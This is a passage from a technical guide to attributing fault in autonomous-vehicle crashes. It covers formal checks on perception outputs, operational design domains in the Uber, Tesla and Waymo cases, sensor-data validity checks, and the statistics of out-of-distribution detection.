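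Their formula is stricter than the sentence. It requires an object that already has a class to keep it, so the Tempe sequence breaks the rule at −5.2 seconds, when "vehicle" became "other". But this result depends on the tracker giving the object the same number before and after the change. If each change of class also produced a new number, the formula would treat the object as several objects, each with a steady class, and the sequence would pass. An investigator should therefore join the tracks before running the check, or use the researchers' alternative, which matches objects by the overlap of their outlines.

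The formula also can't detect a consistent misclassification, because it doesn't compare the assigned class with what the object actually is. It holds even if the software labels a pedestrian "bicycle" from start to finish. It also holds if the software never detects a person, since the formula applies only to objects on the list.

Such checks can still find real errors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied another rule to KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings with human-made labels. The rule was that if an object vanished from the middle of the image, something nearby had to be hiding it. They found inconsistent labels for hidden objects in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, their program found three wrong labels in less than two seconds. Busy scenes take longer because the program compares objects in groups of up to three. For 25 images, the running time rose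 from 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per image to 20 seconds with 40. That is still fast enough for checking the short period before a crash.

*PerceMon* (2021) runs related checks on object lists while the car is driving, using track numbers, classes, scores and outlines. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that turning sensor data into statements such as "a car is ahead" requires further learned modules, which are themselves brittle. Their logic instead checks a network's internal representation of the scene. Its results closely matched what actually happened in robot manipulation tasks, but a court would find a distance between two internal representations much harder to assess than a pedestrian missing from a list.

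### Whether a full specification is possible

All these methods require someone to write the expectation down, and researchers disagree about how far that is possible for perception. One group starts from what people can see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the software's either. The researchers showed about 2,000 participants images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. They measured each change on a scale that starts at 0, for a change that people can't see or that improves the image, and rises towards 1 as the image loses information.

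The experiment produced two limits for frost. The software's accuracy must not fall when frost changes an image by up to 0.84, and the share of images on which the software keeps its original answer must not fall when the change is up to 0.91. The team checked 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

This gives an investigator a defensible answer to the claim that an image was too poor. But the requirement concerns accuracy over many images, so a single failure in a crash doesn't violate it. The scale also compares an altered image with a clean original, which a crash scene lacks unless someone photographs the same place later in better conditions.

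Salay and colleagues instead start from vehicle safety, so they do not have to define a car by its appearance. Labellers can usually agree that a car was stopped ahead, and physics determines how many frames the detector could safely miss. The resulting requirement covers only one hazard, and they leave the risk from all others as an unknown term.

The opposing view is that the data are the specification. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests treating the data as the detailed requirements for a component trained on labelled examples, although it also asks for measurable performance targets. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) attributes to Kästner the view that the model itself is a specification derived from training data. Even Hu and colleagues accept this argument's premise,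 that engineers use machine learning because they can't state clear requirements.

The argument describes well how engineers build these modules, but it is a poor basis for assigning fault. If the model is the specification, no output of the model can violate it, and the investigator can only ask whether the developer should have accepted the model. If the labelled data are the specification, labelling errors matter, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues found contradictory labels in most of the KITTI sequences they checked.

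Two intermediate positions are more useful. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) separates requirements that engineers can write as rules from those they can give only as sample data, and proposes checking how well the samples cover the rules. According to Berry, whose view *Identifying Concerns* also reports, the specification consists of the measures used to test a model, their acceptable values, and the information about the setting that justifies them. A developer usually has records of all three from before the crash.

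Those who doubt complete specifications are probably right. Marko and colleagues point out that even declared operating conditions allow too many combinations to test. But an investigator rarely needs a complete specification. In the stopped-car example, one requirement about 14 frames is enough to decide whether missed detections could have caused the crash. An incomplete specification is a bigger problem when judging the input, because the investigator has to decide whether the module was meant to handle the scene at all.

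### When both modules meet their expectations

In Tempe, the perception module changed an object's class as new data came in, and nothing in the NTSB's description of the software rules this out. After each change, the prediction module forecast the object's path from its new class alone. Both modules worked as designed, but together they repeatedly discarded the evidence that a person was crossing the road.

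*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* explains a standard problem in contract theory: a system can fail even though every component meets its own specification, because one component can still break another's assumption. In this case, prediction worked only if the classes it received from perception rarely changed. Under the usual form of contract, a component has no obligation once its assumption is broken, so strictly speaking prediction was not at fault. If nobody had required perception to keep its classes steady, perception was not at fault either. The defect is then the missing requirement, and whoever managed the interface between the two teams is responsible.

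In Tempe, a useful check would have compared the measured sideways movement with the predicted path along the lane. Checking each module separately would not have exposed the mismatch. Antonante and colleagues criticize monitors that examine a single module's inputs and outputs for this limitation.

Timing can fail in the same way. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) stresses that engineers must limit the total delay from sensor to brakes even if every module meets its own deadline. Suppose four modules each start every 100 milliseconds and always finish within their 100-millisecond deadline. If their clocks are not coordinated, data can wait almost 100 milliseconds before each module and then take up to 100 more to be processed, for a total of nearly 800 milliseconds. At the speed of the car in the Tempe crash, it would travel about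 16 metres in that time.

Engineers can often fix a mismatch between two modules by changing either one, so where they made the repair doesn't show which module was at fault. Uber made its repair in the prediction software. It told the NTSB that when it reran the Tempe sensor data with newer software, the system correctly classified Herzberg 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But the newer software both recognised her as a pedestrian and kept her tracking history, and it included other changes, so the rerun can't show which correction would have been enough.

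## Checking the scene against the declared operating conditions

A written expectation lets an investigator show that an output was wrong, but whether the module is at fault also depends on whether the input was legal. The first evidence is the operational design domain (ODD), the maker's list of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it designed the system. An investigator can compare the crash scene with this list before opening any sensor frames. This is the first of two tests, because a scene within the ODD may still produce images that the module could not handle, for example in glare or fog.

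### How makers write an ODD

California's legal definition of an operational design domain, which Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) quotes, covers geographic area, road type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight. It also allows other constraints.

The standard ISO 34503 arranges such attributes in a hierarchy and sets a format for writing them down. The main branches are scenery (roads, junctions and structures), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own movement). Rain, for instance, falls under weather and can have a limit in millimetres per hour. The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale, where the system drives without constant supervision but only in some conditions. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

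Two people can check the same scene and disagree if the operating conditions have no numerical limits. The operational design domain (ODD) for Uber's test cars in Tempe included most weather but not heavy rain. Britain's Met Office calls steady rain heavy above 4 mm an hour, while American forecasters usually start at about 7.6 mm. At 5 mm an hour, the car would be outside the ODD by the British definition but not by the American one.

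Limits can also depend on each other. With the brakes fully on, a car travelling at 45 mph stops in 29 metres if it slows at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). On a wet road where it slows at only 4 m/s², it needs 51 metres. Suppose rain also reduces the distance at which perception can detect a pedestrian to 45 metres. The ODD may allow both rain and 45 mph, yet together they leave too little room to stop. A careful maker adds a conditional limit, such as a lower speed in rain. Without one, the scene passes every check, and the investigator should report the ODD itself as a possible cause.

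No list of attributes for an operational design domain (ODD) covers everything. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's infrastructure department, describes its list as neither fixed nor exhaustive. An ODD therefore needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. A restrictive rule puts anything unlisted outside the ODD, while a permissive rule puts it inside unless the list bars it. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing and simulation, gives the example of a low-speed shuttle whose ODD includes urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists. If the maker had left pedestrians and cyclists off the list, the restrictive rule would bar the shuttle from those routes, while the permissive rule would let it drive there.

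Under the 2026 UN rules, a system within its ODD must be at least as safe as a competent human driver in preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle-security company. The rules rely more on the maker's safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An investigator should therefore expect to find the detailed reasoning about an ODD in the safety case. The UN group is also preparing an explanatory document, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which covers ODDs and performance in normal, critical and failure situations.

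### The Tempe scene, line by line

The NTSB lists the restrictions on Uber's testing in the Tempe area. The comparison with the night of the crash is short:

| Attribute | Uber's limit | The crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Roads that Uber had mapped in advance | A mapped road |
| Road type | Urban and rural roads, but not highways | A city street |
| Speed | At most 45 mph | 45 mph, then slowing for a turn |
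| Light | Day, twilight or night | Night |
| Weather | Most conditions, but not heavy rain or snow | Clear |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, without accumulated snow | Dry |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No entry | One, pushing a bicycle |

Every attribute that has a declared limit is within it. Speed is the closest to its limit. The car spent about three seconds at the maximum, and because the speeds are given in whole miles per hour, it could have been a few tenths over.

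Even a clear violation of the operational design domain's speed limit would not have excused the perception module's error. At 46 mph the scene would have been outside the domain, but one extra mile per hour barely changes what a laser scanner receives from a woman with a bicycle. An investigator who finds a violated limit should ask whether it could have affected the output in question. For example, snow can hide lane markings and so could explain a lane error, but a misclassified pedestrian on a clear road would need another explanation.

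The last row is the hardest to judge. The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but Uber's restrictions did not exclude them. The company allowed its cars to drive at night, at up to 45 mph, on city streets where people sometimes cross between junctions.

### Why silence is not an exclusion

If the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't mention a condition present in the crash, the maker may want to argue that the condition is excluded, so the scene falls outside the ODD and the wrong output doesn't count as a failure. This argument has some force for an experimental car like Uber's. Uber was still developing its system, had never claimed that it could handle every pedestrian, and had put an operator in the driver's seat to deal with its failures.

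An operator is a safeguard for driving within the operational design domain (ODD) and does not change its limits. If every condition missing from the ODD counted as excluded, the maker could escape any finding, because every scene has some unlisted feature. Elaine Herzberg, for example, was pushing a bicycle, and no ODD is likely to list that. It is fairer to count a condition as inside the ODD if the listed limits allow it and a competent driver would expect to meet it there, unless the maker excluded it in writing before the crash and kept its cars away from it.

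There was good reason to expect people to cross Mill Avenue away from the crosswalk. The NTSB's preliminary report describes an X-shaped brick pattern on the central median, with four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. Nearly three quarters of US pedestrian deaths at the time happened away from junctions. Uber's software even had a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so Uber can hardly claim that this situation was outside the design.

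ISO 21448, a safety standard published in 2022, gives makers a method for finding such gaps. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with harm that can occur even though nothing has broken. The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour by the system. It calls the weakness exposed by that condition a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, where the design leaves something out, or a performance insufficiency, where a component can't do what the design requires.

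The Tempe crash showed signs of both kinds of insufficiency. The specification left out people who cross away from crosswalks, which was an insufficiency of specification. The software's repeated reclassification of Herzberg suggests a performance insufficiency in perception, though this depends on how stable anyone had required the classification to be. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across a traffic lane.

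ISO 21448 requires the maker to search the system's operational design domain (ODD) for foreseeable triggering conditions and estimate the risk from each. The maker can then improve the system, restrict the ODD, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as switching on a motorway system in town. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them, and most of the work is finding unknown hazards and then reducing them.

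An investigator can therefore ask for the maker's list of triggering conditions as it stood before the crash. If the condition is on the list, the maker knew of the hazard and should have a record of how it responded. If a foreseeable condition is missing, the maker's search for triggering conditions was inadequate. In both cases the input is still inside the ODD. Investigators can't use the standard to show that Uber broke a rule, because even the preliminary version came out after the Tempe crash, and the standard does not determine legal liability.

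A triggering condition can be ordinary, as in one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Officers direct traffic on city streets, and vehicles pass in front of them. Waymo changed the software instead of treating the scene as outside its ODD.

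### Who has to enforce the boundary

A declared limit only has an effect if a person or software applies it. In Tempe, the software enforced the route limit by preventing the operator from engaging the system anywhere else, but the operator had to enforce the weather limits. An investigator should record which person or software was responsible for enforcing each limit and check what information was available to them at the time.

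The perception module is a poor choice for detecting when the car has left its operational design domain (ODD). A network that doesn't recognise a row of cones usually gives no sign that it has missed anything, so it can't report that the car has reached a closed lane. A separate monitor works better if it uses other evidence, such as a rain sensor, a map or a schedule of roadworks. The crash record is affected too, because a system won't log an exit from the ODD that it didn't detect.

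Some boundaries also change from hour to hour. Sierra Daily News reports that California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, which driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. If a car crashes in such a zone, the investigator needs to know when the company received the notice and when the car did. If the company received it at 9:02 and the car at 9:20, the module would have been working for 18 minutes where the company should no longer have had a car.

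### Was Autopilot meant for the Key Largo road?

Tesla left drivers to judge whether a road met Autopilot's declared operating conditions. It instructed owners to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. George McGee was using it on a two-lane county road that ended in a T-junction with a stop sign. The road met none of these conditions, but the car still let him switch Autopilot on.

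The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have geofenced the system, using the car's location to confine it to the large roads Tesla designed it for. According to Condon and Krisher (2025) in *Tesla’s Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*, Tesla answered that it expects owners to follow the manual, the warnings in the car and the traffic laws. The company blamed the crash entirely on a distracted driver. After earlier crashes, Tesla had argued more broadly to the NTSB that ODD limits don't apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

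The case against a geofence has some merit, since the driver can see the road and maps contain mistakes. Tesla also insists that its driver assistance makes driving safer. Marquette University Law School notes that the two sides fiercely disputed this at trial. If Tesla is right, a geofence would remove that safety benefit from every smaller road.

Judge Beth Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle. She left that question to the jury, along with whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive, and dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

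The recovered data weaken Tesla's case for relying on the driver to keep the system within its intended conditions. The car had detected the stop sign and the stop line, both of which the manual treated as indicating the wrong kind of road. Those detections were evidence that the car was outside the intended conditions, although they may have come too late for a safe handover. A map check could have shown this miles earlier. The investigator should find out whether the car's map already included the road's type, because if it did, a geofence would have needed no new information.

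The scene was outside the declared conditions, but this matters less for the perception module than for the planning and braking rules, which Tesla had written for a different kind of road. A parked truck looks much the same beside a county road as beside a highway, and the recovered video suggests that perception did detect the parked Tahoe. If perception had missed it, the first question would have been why Autopilot was running there.

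A similar crash today could be judged differently. According to Marquette University Law School, Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a much broader ODD and works on all kinds of roads, so the same junction would be inside its ODD.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's declared ODD in California is among the broadest. It covers all road types, including freeways, at all speed limits and hours, in rain, fog and other weather. The only named exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. The statement does not mention construction zones, although roadworks are a standard item in ODD definitions. PAS 1883, the British specification that preceded ISO 34503, lists them among temporary structures.

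In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists these events and covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

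On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department added that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

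Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" in a statement quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributed the recall to "unusual circumstances". Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

"Recurring" and "isolated" could both be fair, since neither side has published how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly. That number would help measure the module's reliability, but it isn't needed to decide whether the input was legal. Roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving. When the California DMV approved earlier permits, it explained that its rules required applicants to describe commonly occurring conditions in which their vehicles could not operate, so a maker whose cars could not handle roadworks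 could have declared that in its application.

An investigator should check the conditions at the moment when the module had to produce the right output. Otherwise, a mistake made inside the ODD could be classed as outside it because the car then crossed the boundary. For example, Waymo's ODD covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing", and a lawyer might argue that a closed lane isn't accessible. But the cars were on an open freeway when they had to recognise the closure. If a car travelling at 65 mph needed to identify the cones three seconds before reaching them, the images to check were captured about 87 metres before the cones, well inside the ODD.

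Waymo has not used that argument in its recall filing. It treats the entries as a defect in the driving system, which gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. Failing to recognise the zone points to perception, while misplaced priorities point to planning. Because of the "and/or", the filing doesn't show which module was at fault, and the form's field for the cause is blank. The June update doesn't show this either, because it changed both recognition and priorities and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible work zone.

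By late November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways, according to Rivers. In ISO 21448 terms, it had restricted the conditions of use while it worked on the triggering condition. Claims Journal reports that regulators are examining a similar sequence with stopped school buses, where most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed its fix.

Waymo reserves the right to tighten its operating parameters at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather, and these restrictions may not appear in its declared ODD. Earlier in 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). By 20 April it had added weather constraints and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA, yet its ODD statement from August still covers all rain. For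 a crash in a storm, the investigator therefore needs both the public statement and the operating parameters in force at the time.

### An ODD that is too narrow or too vague

A maker can write an operational design domain (ODD) so narrow that almost every crash falls outside it. One sign is a limit that assumes things go well instead of describing operating conditions, such as "when all road users are clearly visible" or "when other drivers obey the law". The first example excludes the cases in which a detector fails. Another sign is a limit that neither the car nor a person enforces. A restriction that first appears in a version written after the crash can't be applied to the earlier scene, so the version dates matter too.

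The fleet's records provide a stronger test. Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) excludes rain, and the fleet logged 10,000 hours in a city where it rains 8% of the time. If the company enforced the exclusion, the cars would have stayed parked or made a safe stop when it rained. If the logs instead show about 800 hours of normal passenger service in rain, the company treated rain as permitted. A court may still care about the written exclusion, but for debugging, rain was one of the module's actual operating conditions.

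The opposite error is an ODD so vague that no scene falls outside it. The usual signs are words like "all", "most" and "as appropriate" without thresholds, and a log with no ODD exits over thousands of hours. A broad ODD can be sound if the safety case includes tests that support a word like "all". A company can also start with a narrow ODD and widen it as its evidence grows. Waymo's 2018 permit for driverless testing in California, for example, covered only parts of five Silicon Valley communities, as Automotive Fleet reported.

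A vague ODD makes the module look worse, because every input counts as legal. It can also hide a decision to declare conditions that nobody had tested. Suppose a company declares all weather but has tested its detector only in light rain. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a downpour, that is a legal input with a bad output, so under the table of verdicts the module is at fault. The investigator should then compare the declaration with the test records. If they show that nobody had tested the detector in heavy rain, whoever approved the all-weather declaration shares responsibility for the failure.

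## Checking the sensor data against what the model could handle

The second test of whether an input was legal concerns the sensor data itself. A car may be on an ordinary city street at five in the afternoon, but if a low sun has turned the middle of the camera image white, no network could find a pedestrian in that part of the image.

Some checks have definite answers, such as whether a frame arrived. Others depend on how closely the input resembled the model's training data, and there is no exact cutoff for that. The definite checks should come first, because resemblance hardly matters if the input was broken.

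### Checks with definite answers

Every network needs its input in a fixed format, but many will process the wrong format without an error message. If a camera update swaps the red and blue channels, the image keeps its size and the network still runs, but red tail lights appear blue in the input. The investigator should compare the recorded input's dimensions, value range and channel order with those of the training images. For laser scans, the investigator should also check the units and the direction of each axis.

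To check exposure, the investigator should count the pixels stuck at the sensor's maximum or minimum value in the area where the person should appear. A pixel at the maximum shows only that the light was at least that bright. A person 80 metres away may cover 350 pixels in an image of 2 million, so glare can erase the person while barely changing the average brightness. The count must use the image the network received, because video meant for people is often processed differently.

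Frame numbers and capture times reveal missing frames. At 20 frames a second, a 200-millisecond gap between consecutive frames means three are missing. A frozen camera is harder to spot if the software keeps sending the last image with new timestamps. But sensor noise makes even images of a motionless scene differ slightly, so consecutive images that match in every bit almost certainly come from a frozen feed.

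Calibration errors and timing errors look alike because both make laser returns land beside an object in the image instead of on it. The investigator can tell them apart by checking data from a moment when the car stood still. If only the timing is wrong, the returns from lamp posts and parked cars will line up with the image, since nothing moved between the two measurements, but they will still be out of place if the calibration is wrong.

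For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, an error of one degree in the calibrated angle shifts objects near the centre by about 29 pixels. A clock offset of 50 milliseconds causes the same shift while the car turns at 20 degrees per second. Comparing the shifts of near and distant objects helps to identify the type of calibration error. If the camera has rotated on its mount, both shift by about the same amount. If it has moved 5 centimetres sideways, a post 10 metres away shifts by about 8 pixels and a post 50 metres away by less than 2.

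Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past it, so a patch that hardly changes during ten seconds of driving is probably dirt or part of the car's body. An older recording from the same camera will show which. A blocked laser scanner may return nothing from one direction, or only very short distances. The investigator must also allow for the scanner's normal blind areas close to the car, which were an issue in the 2023 Cruise collision.

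A failed check, like a violated operating limit, matters only if it could explain the error. A dirty rear camera, for example, doesn't explain why the car missed a pedestrian ahead. If the failure is relevant, responsibility usually moves to whatever spoiled the data or should have detected the problem, such as the camera's software or the lens-cleaning system. It stays with the perception module if that module was required to report a blocked lens.

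### Glare, fog and dust in Tesla's software

Glare and fog are harder to judge than a frozen camera, because the sensor may work as designed but still capture too little information. NHTSA is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect degraded camera visibility and warn the driver.

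In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

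In these crashes, the object detector had to find the vehicle ahead, while the degradation software had to recognise poor visibility. NHTSA's questions about the degradation software's training data suggest that it is also a learned module. An image full of glare may be outside the object detector's input domain, but the degradation software was built to recognise such images. An investigator should judge separately for each module whether the input was legal, because glare may excuse the detector's failure to find the vehicle but not the degradation software's failure to issue an alert.

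NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Its examples are airborne obscurants and light sources. According to the letter, wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some bright light. An investigator can use this to ask whether the car could have improved its own input. If the wipers were off in the rain, the car's failure to run them partly caused the poor image.

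The rest of the definition works for collecting relevant crashes but not for judging whether the input was legal. A condition counts as reduced visibility only if it stops the system from classifying things properly, so using the definition to excuse a wrong classification would be circular.

NHTSA also asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An investigator could compare such figures with the car's stopping distance. The agency also asked which conditions make the system disengage, which it recognises but keeps driving through, and which it can't recognise at all.

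The letter also quotes public statements from social media. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the system "can operate in all conditions", and the company wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". These claims would make it hard for Tesla to argue that ordinary fog was outside the intended conditions, although social media posts are not specifications and Tesla tells drivers to supervise the system.

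Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update. An investigator would need to know whether the crashed car had it, because a washed-out video may not show what the network received.

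Tesla's answers about its system's limits and training data were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight other answers. The public may never see any of these answers. An earlier Tesla response has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). By early December the agency had not announced a recall. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

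### How to score an unfamiliar input

A clear, valid image can still be unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) lists this among the ways a module can fail, since the code runs successfully but the result is expected to be wrong. An investigator can't tell from that label alone whether the module was meant to handle the input.

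An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest scores use the network's own confidence. If z_k is the network's raw score for class k, the usual calculation is:

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j)

unfamiliarity = 1 − the largest p_k

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.94, so the unfamiliarity is 0.06. Raw scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 give a top probability of 0.40, so the unfamiliarity is 0.60.

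Class probabilities can be a poor sign of whether an object is unfamiliar, because they must add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) give the example in *ALOOD* of a deer in front of a detector whose training data had no animals. The detector may assign the deer to another class, possibly with high confidence, or miss it altogether, which leaves no detection to score.

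Distance-based scores use the values inside the network. Each image produces a long list of numbers at every layer, called its features. The developer stores the features of the training images, computes those of the new image, and measures how far away its k nearest neighbours are:

D(x) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖², summed over the k nearest training images x_i

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x. The distance means little on its own, so the investigator also computes it for images of familiar scenes that the model did not train on. If only 2% of those are further from the training data than the crash image, the crash image is unusual by this measure.

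Kösel and colleagues instead compare directions in feature space. Their method converts the features of each object in a laser scan into the same form that a language model uses for phrases such as "This object is a car", then flags any object that matches none of the known classes well. Developers usually set the threshold for a match so that the detector accepts about 95% of familiar objects.

Other methods model the training data as a whole. A density model estimates how probable an input is. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. A large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

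Fog can mislead both reconstruction error and density. It removes detail, which can make a foggy image easier to reconstruct than a clear image of a busy street. A model can also assign its highest density to an atypical image. Suppose it describes images by 10,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of a typical image's features add up to about 10,000. An image with every feature at exactly 0 has a sum of 0, yet the model gives it the highest density.

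### Results on driving data

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested how well several scores identify frames in which a laser-based detector missed something. They used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A detection more than 3 metres from the true position also counted as a miss. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 counted as errors.

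| Score | Area under the curve | Correct frames flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low detection confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Confidence had an area under the curve below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame. The trained monitors did best, but they learned from labelled errors, so they predict misses and do not directly measure unfamiliarity.

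A flag from even the best monitor is weak evidence that a particular frame contains an error. At the 95% setting, the monitor flags about 872 frames with errors and 3,870 without, so a flagged frame has an 18% chance of containing an error, compared with 15% across all frames. A missing flag is more informative, because only about 4% of unflagged frames contain an error. With a stricter threshold that catches half the errors, 27% of flagged frames contain one.

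Kösel and colleagues also used nuScenes, with nine object categories left out of training. With one version of the detector, their method had the best area under the curve, but an older method had a lower error rate at the 95% setting. The older method learns from artificial objects made by rescaling familiar ones, which suits the many small unfamiliar objects in nuScenes. The new method did much better than the older one with a different version of the detector, so an investigator can't assume that the best method for one network is the best for another.

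The phrase "false positive rate at 95%" can also mean opposite things. Kösel and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Yatbaz and colleagues use it for the share of correct frames that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of errors. An expert's report should define the term before giving a number.

Error rates may not carry over to new places either. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested anomaly detectors on surveillance video, adjusting the threshold until the miss rate equaled the false alarm rate. This shared rate averaged 35% when the detectors were calibrated and tested on the same dataset, and 50%, the same as guessing, when they were tested on a different one. The result is a good reason to ask for error rates measured with the car's own sensors on similar roads, even though it comes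 from surveillance video rather than driving.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a much better detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, then out of every 10,000 inputs it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, or 16%, are unfamiliar.

If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs before the test, known as the prior, the chance that a flagged input is unfamiliar is:

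0.95π ÷ (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π))

| Prior | Chance that a flagged input is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% |

The probability that a flagged input is really unfamiliar depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The area under the ROC curve doesn't reflect this because it stays the same whether they are common or rare. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer average precision when unfamiliar data are rare.

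One way to estimate the prior is to have reviewers label a random sample of frames from the fleet's ordinary driving and count how many show something unfamiliar. But unfamiliar inputs may be more common before crashes. If a crash is 40 times as likely with an unfamiliar input as with a familiar one, a share of 1% in ordinary driving becomes 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.99), or about 29%, among crashes.

The figure of 40 would have to come from records of earlier crashes, which may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. If crashes in fog are missing from the records, the prior for fog will be too low. An investigator who assumes without evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause most crashes has assumed part of the conclusion.

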